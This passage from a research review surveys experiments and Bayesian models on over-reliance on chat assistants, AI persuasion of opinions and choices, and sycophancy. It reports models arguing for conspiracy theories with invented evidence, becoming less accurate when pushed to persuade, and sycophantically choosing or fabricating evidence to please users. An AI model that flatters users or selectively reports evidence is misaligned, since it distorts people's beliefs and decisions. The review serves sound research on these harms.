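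*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) separated the effects of explanations and sources. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Adding clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Noticing inconsistencies in an explanation, such as two contradictory statements, also reduced over-reliance.

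Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. The same experiments support this idea, since people who saw explanations thought the answers were better and asked fewer follow-up questions. A study that compares a bare answer with an explained and fully sourced one could not separate these effects. It is better to vary explanations and sources independently, so that each participant gets both, either one alone, or neither.

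### Copying and checking

Because a chat answer may be only partly right, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend scoring acceptance separately for each part of the answer and comparing the user's draft with the final text. They also suggest recording whether people check what they read. Someone who accepts every answer without checking may look well calibrated if the assistant happened to make no mistakes.

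Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in an assistant's material and logged participants' clicks, scrolling, typing and copying in detail. The 77 participants ranked items by their importance for survival, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each attempt. The assistant's material contained 11 errors for the article and 20 for the trip, including false admission prices and places that weren't in the city. The over-reliance score on these two tasks was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text.

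Several habits distinguished people with high scores from people with low ones:

- **Copying:** On the trip task, people with high scores typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low scores did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- **Reading the task first:** Some people with low scores began by reading the instructions or article carefully. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high scores.
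- **Going back to the answer:** When ranking survival items, some people with high scores returned to the assistant's answer for each item. People with low scores tended to read it once and then do the ranking themselves.
- **Hesitating, then accepting:** A small group paused for a long time and rewrote their question to the assistant, but adopted its answer anyway.

These habits are signs of over-reliance but haven't been shown to cause it. Part of the link between copying and the score is also automatic, because pasting more of the assistant's text brings in more planted errors. A short itinerary will contain fewer errors than a long one even if neither writer checked anything. Liu and colleagues hope software could use such signs to intervene while someone is working. To find out whether that helps, researchers would need to randomly assign the intervention and check that it doesn't also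 discourage people from copying correct material.

Checking an answer seems a more direct sign of care. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on their own habits. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted at least one non-AI source on every question and 63 never did. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, and those who had more trust in chatbots checked less. Access to a search engine therefore doesn't ensure that people check the wrong answers.

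Checking also didn't guarantee success. People who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, while those who consulted more AI sources were slightly more accurate. The choice of questions may explain the first result. Yazan and colleagues took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so someone who looked them up could easily find the same mistake. (They had planned to use questions that chatbots had previously got wrong, but newer models could answer most of them.)

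The study also randomly gave some participants a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" These participants agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often than those given the neutral version. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large but fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth may therefore have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, rather than worse at spotting errors.

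Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, trying to check it, and finding the error. They note that most studies record only whether people relied on the answer in the end. Two people might leave the same wrong admission price in their itineraries, one because they never checked it and the other because they found the same price on an outdated website. A reminder to check might help the first person, but the second needs a better source.

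## Measuring belief change after an assistant argues a case

Many questions that people bring to an assistant, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, have no wrong answer for a researcher to plant. Researchers instead have the assistant argue for one side and measure how much people's opinions change. The same design works for factual beliefs, including false ones.

### The basic design

A typical experiment has four steps:

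1. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Software randomly assigns each person to an assistant that argues for the statement, an assistant that argues against it, or a placebo conversation.
3. Participants rate the same statement again.
4. Some weeks later, the researchers contact participants and ask once more.

In almost all the experiments below, researchers told the model to persuade and paid people to take part. The results therefore show how far a model can move people under these conditions, not how much opinions change when people choose to consult an assistant that nobody has told to take a side. An eight-week field experiment, described later, comes closer to that situation. Experiments on sycophancy test assistants that favour the user's side instead of an assigned one.

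### Adjusting for the first answer

Comparing only the groups' final answers would be imprecise, because opinions vary widely to begin with, and one group may happen to start out more favourable. Researchers therefore usually include the first answer in a regression:

final belief = a + b × treatment + c × initial belief + error

Treatment is 1 for people who talked to the persuasive assistant and 0 for people who had a placebo conversation, so b is the effect of the persuasion. Suppose the average answer rises from 52 to 60 in the treated group and from 50 to 51 in the placebo group. The final averages differ by 9 points, but the treated group started 2 points higher. If c is 0.8, that initial difference accounts for 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 of the 9 points, and the estimated effect is 7.4 points.

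Comparing the two groups' changes would give 8 − 1 = 7. This assumes that c is 1, meaning that one group's initial 2-point lead remains in full at the end. The lead usually shrinks, because an unusually high or low first answer partly reflects a passing mood or a careless click. The regression estimates c, the share of the lead that remains.

When an assistant argues for a claim with some people and against it with others, researchers reverse the sign of the change for those who heard arguments against, so that a positive number always means movement towards the assistant's side. Otherwise, if arguments in favour raise agreement by 8 points and arguments against lower it by 8, the average change is 0, even though both groups moved. With the sign reversed, the average is 8. Reporting the two sides separately is still useful, because 8 could also be the average of 15 and 1.

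### One effect in different units

Researchers report persuasion in several units, which makes studies hard to compare. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, give the same result in three. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 discuss an economic misconception, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, with Americans who believed it. Among people who received no warning about the model:

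- Average agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. That is 30% of the scale's length, or 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100.
- The standard deviation was about 1.4 points, so the fall was 0.84 SD.
- 34.4% of people reversed their view, meaning that they dropped the misconception completely or agreed with the opposite statement.

The third figure can't be calculated from the other two because it depends on how close people were to changing sides. Some papers also use "percentage points" for points on a scale from 0 to 100, while others use it for changes in the share of people who hold a view. If everyone moves up 10 points on the scale, and 25% of people started less than 10 points below the midpoint, the share above the midpoint rises by 25 percentage points.

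### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 participants in total, all in the UK. Nineteen language models argued for 707 political stances in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the assistant, these conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to see what increased the effect.

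| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 with GPT-4o, 3.6 with GPT-4.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
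| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversations over single messages, but their experiments were much smaller. The new result suggests that a single message is a weaker substitute for a live chat than their results implied.

Models were more persuasive when they gave more information in the conversation. Across the eight persuasion strategies the researchers tried, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The strategies also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the claims caused the increase.

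In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested the amount of text directly. They compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. Relative to a placebo chat, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54.

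The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters and limited one version of the AI to replies of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half. The unrestricted AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted version did no better than the debaters. So the AI's advantage depended on how much and how fast it could write. Short, slow replies may be less persuasive for reasons other than containing fewer facts.

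#### More claims, less accuracy

In the experiments with 19 models, the researchers had an AI check 466,769 of the models' claims. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the most persuasive versions of the models tended to be less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

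The false claims may have been a by-product of making more claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

Combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift people's beliefs by an estimated 15.9 points, with 30% of the claims inaccurate. One month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial shift in their beliefs remained.

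### Elections and campaign advertisements

People may hold firmer opinions about candidates than about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the US, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

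The effects were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the effects may not carry over to real campaigns (Nature Asia, 2025).

Comparisons with advertisements from older studies are also risky, because the participants and the setting differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) therefore tested an advertisement and several models in the same experiment. The paper's two experiments had 19,145 participants in total. One issue was whether immigrants living in the US illegally should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Compared with a video unrelated to politics, a campaign advertisement raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with four models raised it by 20.3 points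 on average.

For the other issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead used an estimate from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples. This gave 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the models, but the comparison is less reliable because people were not randomly assigned to see the advertisement or talk to a model.

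Even the immigration result doesn't show that the models had better arguments. The advertisement lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chat ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the model. A campaign can also show an advertisement to people who would never start a conversation with a chatbot. (The 20.3 points are a share of people, so they don't mean that these models were twice as persuasive as those that moved opinions by 9.4 points on a scale.)

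The second experiment tested models from late 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest estimated effect, at 18.7 percentage points, and xAI's Grok 4 had the smallest, at 11.8. Chen and colleagues also reused the instruction to rely on facts and evidence, and this time it made no difference overall. It raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0.

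### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a model argued against conspiracy theories that people believed. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to test whether a model could also make people more likely to believe such theories.

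The 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Choosing undecided people left room for belief to rise or fall. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
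|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it. But very large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

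Costello and colleagues left out a placebo group because earlier studies had found almost no change after an unrelated chat. Without one, any general drift in the answers would distort the figures for each side. If everyone's belief would have risen by 2 points anyway, the real effects in the first row would be 11.6 and 14.1. The difference between the two groups would still be 25.7 points.

The 13.6-point rise equals 1.19 standard deviations (SD). That figure is large partly because the study admitted only people in the middle of the scale, whose first answers had an SD of about 11 points. In a more varied sample with an SD of 28 points, the same rise would be 0.49 SD.

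#### Accurate arguments and refusals

Telling the model to be accurate cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds, partly because in about 15% of these conversations the model failed to argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. A model can mislead people with true statements if it picks suggestive facts and leaves out the context.

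The rows in the table come from separate samples, so the comparison between them is not randomised. Participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two. But the case against conspiracy theories worked about equally well in all three, which makes it less likely that the third group was harder to persuade.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. The researchers rightly kept these conversations in the group assigned to hear the case for the theory, since dropping them could have undone the benefit of random assignment.

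After the final measurement, people who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI might have misled them, and a second model then corrected the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The correction was immediate and addressed the exact claims each person had heard, but people misled by an assistant in everyday life may never get such a correction.

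### Persuasion by argument or by deference

People who change their minds after a conversation may have found the arguments convincing or deferred to the assistant's recommendation. One way to tell these apart is to have the assistant give its recommendation without any arguments.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,269 participants judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram and save five people. Before answering, they read a short transcript of advice either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. When ChatGPT gave reasons, 70% of people advised to push the stranger thought it was right, compared with 27% of those advised against it. Without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%. The results were similar when the researchers attributed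 the advice to a human "moral advisor".

The reasons made no measurable difference, although the advice itself had a large influence. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the advice for or the advice against moved people more. Participants also read someone else's conversation and could not ask questions.

Other experiments on moral advice have had mixed results on whether giving reasons makes the advice more persuasive. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), recommendations with reasons moved people's judgements more than unexplained ones did. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had people talk to a live model and found that good reasons were no more persuasive than none, while absurd reasons may have made the model less persuasive. People may therefore follow advice without a good argument for it,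 but still notice when the argument is very bad.

Arguments seem to matter more on policy questions, where models that gave more information were usually more persuasive. This may be because people learn new facts about immigration or tax from a model, whereas the considerations in the bridge dilemma are obvious from the start.

#### Warning people about political bias

Another approach is to keep the model's instructions the same and change what people think of the model. In their 2,144-person experiment on economic misconceptions, DiGiuseppe and Robison warned some participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest warning included a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

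After this warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points instead of 1.20, a 28% smaller change. The share of people who reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who saw the warning wrote more and argued more with the model, so they did not simply stop paying attention. Their objections also changed the conversation, and the 28% reduction includes any effect those changes had on their beliefs.

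The warning may have blocked more than 28% of the persuasion. Everyone in the experiment started out agreeing with a misconception, so some would probably have given a lower second answer anyway, and without a placebo group, we can't tell how many. If 0.20 of the 1.20-point fall was unrelated to persuasion, the warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00, or 34%, but most of the model's influence remained under either estimate.

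### From opinions to choices

A change of opinion does not necessarily lead to a different choice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested how advice affects a choice with a right answer. Participants decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per payment and 3%.

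Before any market gains or losses, someone who pays in 50 units keeps (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 with Fund A and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 with Fund B. Someone who pays in 100 units keeps 89.2 with Fund A and 91.2 with Fund B. The market affects both funds equally, so for almost any amount, one fund is certain to pay more, and the better choice doesn't depend on the investor's attitude to risk.

The chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, promoted one of the two funds, chosen at random. The table shows how many people chose the better fund.

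| Adviser | When it promoted the better fund | When it promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, paid to persuade | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. The ordinary chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The group without advice took part on different days, so these two estimates hold only if that group was otherwise similar. Adjusting for participants' characteristics changed them only slightly, to 21.6 and 30.2 points. The 53-point gap between the chatbot's two versions is more reliable because the fund it promoted was chosen at random.

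Users of the bank's chatbot knew that the bank might earn a bonus from their choice, but this knowledge did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. They did not know which fund would earn the bonus, so they couldn't tell which way the advice might be slanted. The warning about political bias included the direction of the bias, which may be why it had more effect.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both opinions and actions. Models tried to persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Compared with a placebo chat, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

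Versions of the assistant that changed opinions more did not reliably win more signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few versions to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship. But giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for producing signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. The models mostly changed the opinions of people who did not yet support a cause, and won most of the extra signatures from people who already did.

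## What repeated agreement should do to a user's confidence

A sycophantic assistant may agree with its user several times in one conversation. Three theoretical models from 2026 use Bayes' rule to predict how this would affect someone who reasons well. The predicted effects range from near-certainty about false claims to no distortion on average, mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about what the user knows.

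### Five agreements in a row

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1. When new evidence arrives,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose an honest assistant supports a user's claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Each agreement then doubles the odds that the claim is true. A user who starts at 50% should be 97% confident after five agreements (odds of 32 to 1).

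Now suppose half of the replies agree regardless of the truth, and the other half are honest. The probability of agreement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 for a true claim and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 for a false one, so each agreement should multiply the odds by only 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.29. After five agreements, a user who knows the rate of automatic agreement reaches 78% confidence in the claim, while a user who takes every reply as honest still reaches 97%.

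Only an honest reply can disagree, so a disagreement is as informative as before and divides both users' odds by 3. If the claim is false, we expect seven of ten replies to agree and three to disagree. After ten such replies, the naive user is 83% sure of the claim and the informed user is 18% sure. With these numbers, naive users tend to become more confident in a false claim whenever more than about 36% of replies agree automatically.

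The calculation treats each reply as a separate draw. But automatic agreement might be a fixed trait, so that half of all assistants always agree and the other half are honest. A long run of agreement then suggests that the user has an assistant that always agrees.

| Agreements in a row | Naive user | Knows that half of replies agree automatically | Knows that half of assistants always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
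| 1 | 67% | 56% | 56% |
| 3 | 89% | 68% | 59% |
| 5 | 97% | 78% | 57% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 93% | 53% |

By the tenth agreement, the user in the last column has learned a lot about the assistant and very little about the claim.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths model an assistant that supplies examples instead of verdicts. Their user reasons correctly but takes the examples for a fair sample.

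Wason's 2-4-6 puzzle shows how overconfident users can become if they treat an example chosen to fit their guess as a random one. Suppose the real rule is "any three even numbers", and the user suspects "even numbers that rise by 2". The even numbers up to 20 form 1,000 possible triplets, counting different orders and repeats, and only eight of them rise by 2 each time. The assistant offers 8-10-12. If it drew this triplet at random from those that fit the real rule, the chance of drawing it would be 1 in 8 under the user's rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broader one. The user should then multiply the odds of the narrow rule against the broader one by 125. But if the assistant picked a triplet to fit the user's guess, 8-10-12 was equally likely under both rules, and the odds shouldn't change.

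Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that users' average belief stays the same when they voice guesses in proportion to their beliefs and the assistant replies with examples drawn from whichever rule they named. If 100 users each give one rule a probability of 60% and another 40%, their average belief in the first rule stays at 60%, whether or not it is correct. But as the conversations continue, about 60 users become almost certain of the first rule and about 40 become almost certain of the second. If the examples were drawn from the true rule instead, all 100 would eventually find it.

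#### The rule-discovery experiment

To test this, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for a version of Wason's task. Participants received triplets from an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 instead of proposing their own. Everyone saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. They then did the same after each of two more triplets. The real rule was that all three numbers had to be even.

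| How the assistant chose triplets | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth version, which had instructions to praise and validate participants but none about triplets, 11.8% found the rule.

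The ordinary assistant's results were similar to those of the version designed to fit people's guesses. Even that version gave only triplets that were consistent with the real rule.

The evidence on discovery is weaker than the evidence on confidence. Among people shown triplets that contradicted their guesses, 14.1% discovered the rule, compared with 8.4% of those shown triplets that fit their guesses, but the difference was not statistically significant. A contradictory triplet such as 2-8-14 rules out "rises by 2" but still fits "rises by equal steps", so it may have moved some people from one wrong rule to another, whereas random triplets could rule out many wrong guesses at once.

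People rated their confidence in whatever rule they had in mind at the time. A large fall in confidence was appropriate in the random group, since 70% hadn't found the rule. About 16% of that group gave no final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose triplets the assistant matched to their guesses, but these missing ratings are too few to explain a gap of 66 points. The 5-point rise with the ordinary assistant is less certain, because no group rated their guesses again without seeing new triplets.

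### How false certainty builds up in simulated conversations

The user in that model never suspects the assistant. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum (2026) simulated conversations with users who do, and Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, restates their model and extends it. The user starts out 50% sure of a claim, and each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. Someone who is 70% sure of the claim voices support for it 70% of the time.
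2. The assistant privately gathers several pieces of evidence.
3. The assistant reports one piece. At a set rate, called the sycophancy rate, it chooses whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just voiced, and it may invent the evidence. Otherwise, it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues define the users and assistants in levels, each of which reasons about the one before:

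- **Level 0:** an impartial assistant, which reports evidence at random.
- **Level 1:** a naive user, who assumes the assistant is impartial.
- **Level 2:** a sycophantic assistant, which chooses replies that will please a naive user.
- **Level 3:** an informed user, who knows that the assistant may be sycophantic but not how often. This user estimates the sycophancy rate and the truth of the claim together.

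Sycophantic replies can make an undecided user certain of a false view through feedback. If the user happens to voice that view first, a sycophantic reply strengthens their belief in it, which makes them more likely to voice it again and receive more support. Another user with the same starting belief may happen to voice the true view and become certain of that instead. In Konigsberg's simulations, about 45% of naive users became certain of the false view when the sycophancy rate was high.

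#### Why true statements aren't enough

Chandra and colleagues then prevented the assistant from inventing evidence. This reduced false certainty, but false certainty still increased with sycophancy because the assistant could choose which true evidence to report.

Suppose, as before, that each study of a question supports a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.4. The assistant reads four studies and accurately reports one that supports the user's claim, if any does. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% if the claim is false and 99.8% if it is true. A supporting study should therefore multiply the user's odds that the claim is true by only 1.15, but a user who thinks the assistant picked the study at random will double them.

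#### Why informing users helps only partly

An informed user who notices that the assistant nearly always agrees will raise their estimate of its sycophancy rate and discount its replies. This made false certainty much rarer in the simulations. In Konigsberg's runs, false certainty fell from about 45% to almost zero at a high sycophancy rate.

Chandra and colleagues found that users who had been informed about sycophancy were still significantly more prone to false certainty than with an impartial assistant when the sycophancy rate was between 10% and 50%. Above about 60%, the risk declined because the sycophancy became easy to detect. Some risk remained even when users were informed and the assistant was limited to true statements. For informed users, this assistant was more misleading than one that could make things up, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as sycophancy.

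An ideal reasoner whose assumptions about assistants are right on average will become 99% sure of a false claim in no more than about 1% of conversations. That could still affect many people if a billion use assistants. Real users may be at greater risk, since few could do the calculations this requires.

Konigsberg adds a friend who talks to the user afterwards and trusts what the user reports. Informed users passed on 85% to 95% as much distortion as naive users did. Konigsberg suggests that informed users' bias is harder to notice because their views sound moderate. But the measure of distortion counts any difference between what the friend believes and what the friend would have believed if the user had consulted an impartial assistant. Some of the distortion may therefore be lost information rather than false belief, because an informed user who learned little from a sycophantic assistant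 has little to pass on.

### Slant that users expect

In Conlon and Schwardmann's theoretical model, the assistant has useful information of its own but shifts its answer towards the user's leaning. Users know roughly how large this slant tends to be and subtract it.

Suppose two people are deciding how much of £1,000 to invest. One favours £600 and the other £400. The assistant's best estimate is £500, but it moves £50 towards each person's view to please them, so it recommends £550 to the first and £450 to the second. Both people give their own view and the assistant's information equal weight.

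If they expect a slant of £50, they both work out that the assistant's real estimate is £500 and settle on £550 and £450, which shrinks the gap between them from £200 to £100. If they expect no slant, they take the recommendations at face value and settle on £575 and £425, a gap of £150. In this case, sycophancy makes them converge less, but it doesn't push them further apart.

In general,

change in gap = weight on the assistant × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

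When people correctly expect how slanted the answers are, the slant cancels out and the gap between them narrows. The gap would widen here only if the unexpected part of the slant exceeded £100, so that the assistant seemed to recommend more than £600 to one person and less than £400 to the other.

A slant that users expect can still do harm if it varies from answer to answer. Users who know only the average slant can't tell how much to subtract from a particular answer, so they should give the assistant less weight. If the slant is as uncertain as the assistant's own estimate, the ideal weight in this example falls from one half to one third.

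The model fits Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which a sycophantic assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together, though less so if they rarely used AI. But Conlon and Schwardmann offer the model to explain those results, so the fit isn't an independent test of it.

### The assumptions that matter

The models give different results partly because they describe different kinds of sycophancy. A user who knows that an assistant always adds £50 to its answers can subtract it and recover all the information. A user who knows that half of the replies agree automatically can't tell which half, so some information is lost. If every reply agrees automatically, there is no information to recover. Knowing about sycophancy therefore helps more when it shifts an answer than when it replaces the answer with automatic agreement.

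#### Do users expect sycophancy?

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people solved problems with chatbots that differed in how sycophantic they were, and mostly didn't notice the difference. Some blamed their own prompts when the more sycophantic chatbot gave poor help, though one participant took its agreement "with a grain of salt".

Telling people about sycophancy may not be enough to make them allow for it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with an assistant instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the assistant might agree with them even when they were wrong, with or without a further warning about harm. These banners lowered moral trust in the assistant by 0.16 to 0.18 SD, but reduced people's belief that they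 were in the right by only 0.08 to 0.09 SD, which was not statistically significant.

That result is a problem for models in which awareness leads to discounting, but it doesn't refute them. The results for this belief are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.20 SD, which is larger than the 0.15 SD the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest. The banner also stated that the assistant "may" agree but not how often, which users need to know to decide how much to discount its agreement. Everyone talked to a sycophantic assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how much influence there was for the banner to remove.

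#### Are the replies independent?

Someone who hears the same argument five times in different words has only one piece of evidence. In the first example, five honest replies that all rest on one article should raise the user's confidence from 50% to 67%, rather than to the 97% that five independent replies would justify. If the user's original belief also came from that article, even the first agreement adds little. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who overlook this kind of overlap and mistake agreement for independent confirmation.

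#### Does outside evidence reach the user?

The simulated users learn about the claim only from the assistant. Real people can also look things up, which could correct a naive user. In the example where half of the replies agree automatically, checking about 41% of all replies against an independent source that is as informative as an honest reply would be enough to stop the average drift towards a false claim.

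Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, analyse users who check surprising answers more often than expected ones. If the user in the example checked only the replies that disagreed, they would check just 30% of replies to a false claim, which is too few to stop the drift. Cheng and Reshidi also show that checking surprising answers more often can give a company an incentive to make its model sycophantic. If the model is less reliable than advertised, answers close to what users already believe attract fewer checks that could expose this. They assume this checking behaviour and don't measure it, so it needs testing with real users.

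### Measurements that would tell the models apart

Comparing average confidence can't show whether users naively gain confidence from agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between objective, ordinary and sycophantic assistants. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, we would expect this result because an informative answer increases people's certainty by the same amount whether or not it agrees with them. But the same result could also occur if naive users gained confidence from agreement and people who heard objections gained as much from learning something new. Researchers should therefore record how likely people think a particular claim is, and use claims that the researchers know to be true or false.

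Researchers can measure users' awareness of sycophancy before the chat by asking how often the assistant would agree with someone whose claim is true, and how often with someone whose claim is false. If a user answers 90% and 70%, each agreement should multiply their odds by 1.29, the ratio of the two answers. If their odds double instead, they expect sycophancy but fail to allow for it. A user who answers 80% and 40% and doubles their odds is reasoning correctly from a mistaken view of the assistant. A more accurate description of the assistant might help this user, but the first would need help applying what they already know.

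To test how people combine replies, researchers could randomly assign participants to receive one, three, five or ten agreements, and tell some of them truthfully how the assistant produces its answers. If confidence still rises at the naive rate among those who were told, they aren't discounting the repeated agreement. If it levels off, they may suspect that the assistant agrees automatically, or they may have noticed that the replies repeat the same evidence. Giving half the participants new evidence in each reply would help separate these explanations.

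To test whether people mistake selected examples for a fair sample, researchers could repeat the rule-discovery task and tell a random half of participants that the assistant chooses triplets to fit their guess. If Batista and Griffiths are right that people make this mistake, telling participants should remove most of the rise in confidence.

Testing Conlon and Schwardmann's model requires a different experiment, in which people first practise with either a mildly or a strongly slanted assistant, and then everyone uses the strongly slanted one. If people learn to expect slant and subtract it, users with opposite leanings should end up closer together after practising with the strongly slanted assistant than after practising with the mild one. In all of these experiments, researchers should also log outside searches, separately for replies that agree with the user and replies that disagree,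 because a user who corrects a false belief by looking it up may never have discounted the assistant's replies.

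## Measuring whether agreeable answers reinforce what users already think

Researchers have tested whether an agreeable assistant reinforces users' views by comparing it with no assistant, an ordinary one and a critical one. These comparisons measure different effects, so some results only seem to conflict.

### The basic experiment

A simple version has five steps:

1. Participants read about a decision and say which way they are leaning.
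2. Software randomly assigns them to no chat, an ordinary assistant or a more agreeable one.
3. People in the two chat groups discuss the decision with their assistant.
4. Everyone makes a final choice.
5. Everyone rates how confident they are in that choice.

The no-chat group also has to state a leaning. Asking people only which way they lean ("a little" or "a lot") probably commits them less than asking for an exact amount.

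Confidence questions can also affect the result. In the first experiment in *Rating our certainty*, people's opinions of paintings became more polarised when they were asked how confident they were. Asking about confidence after the final choice is therefore safer.

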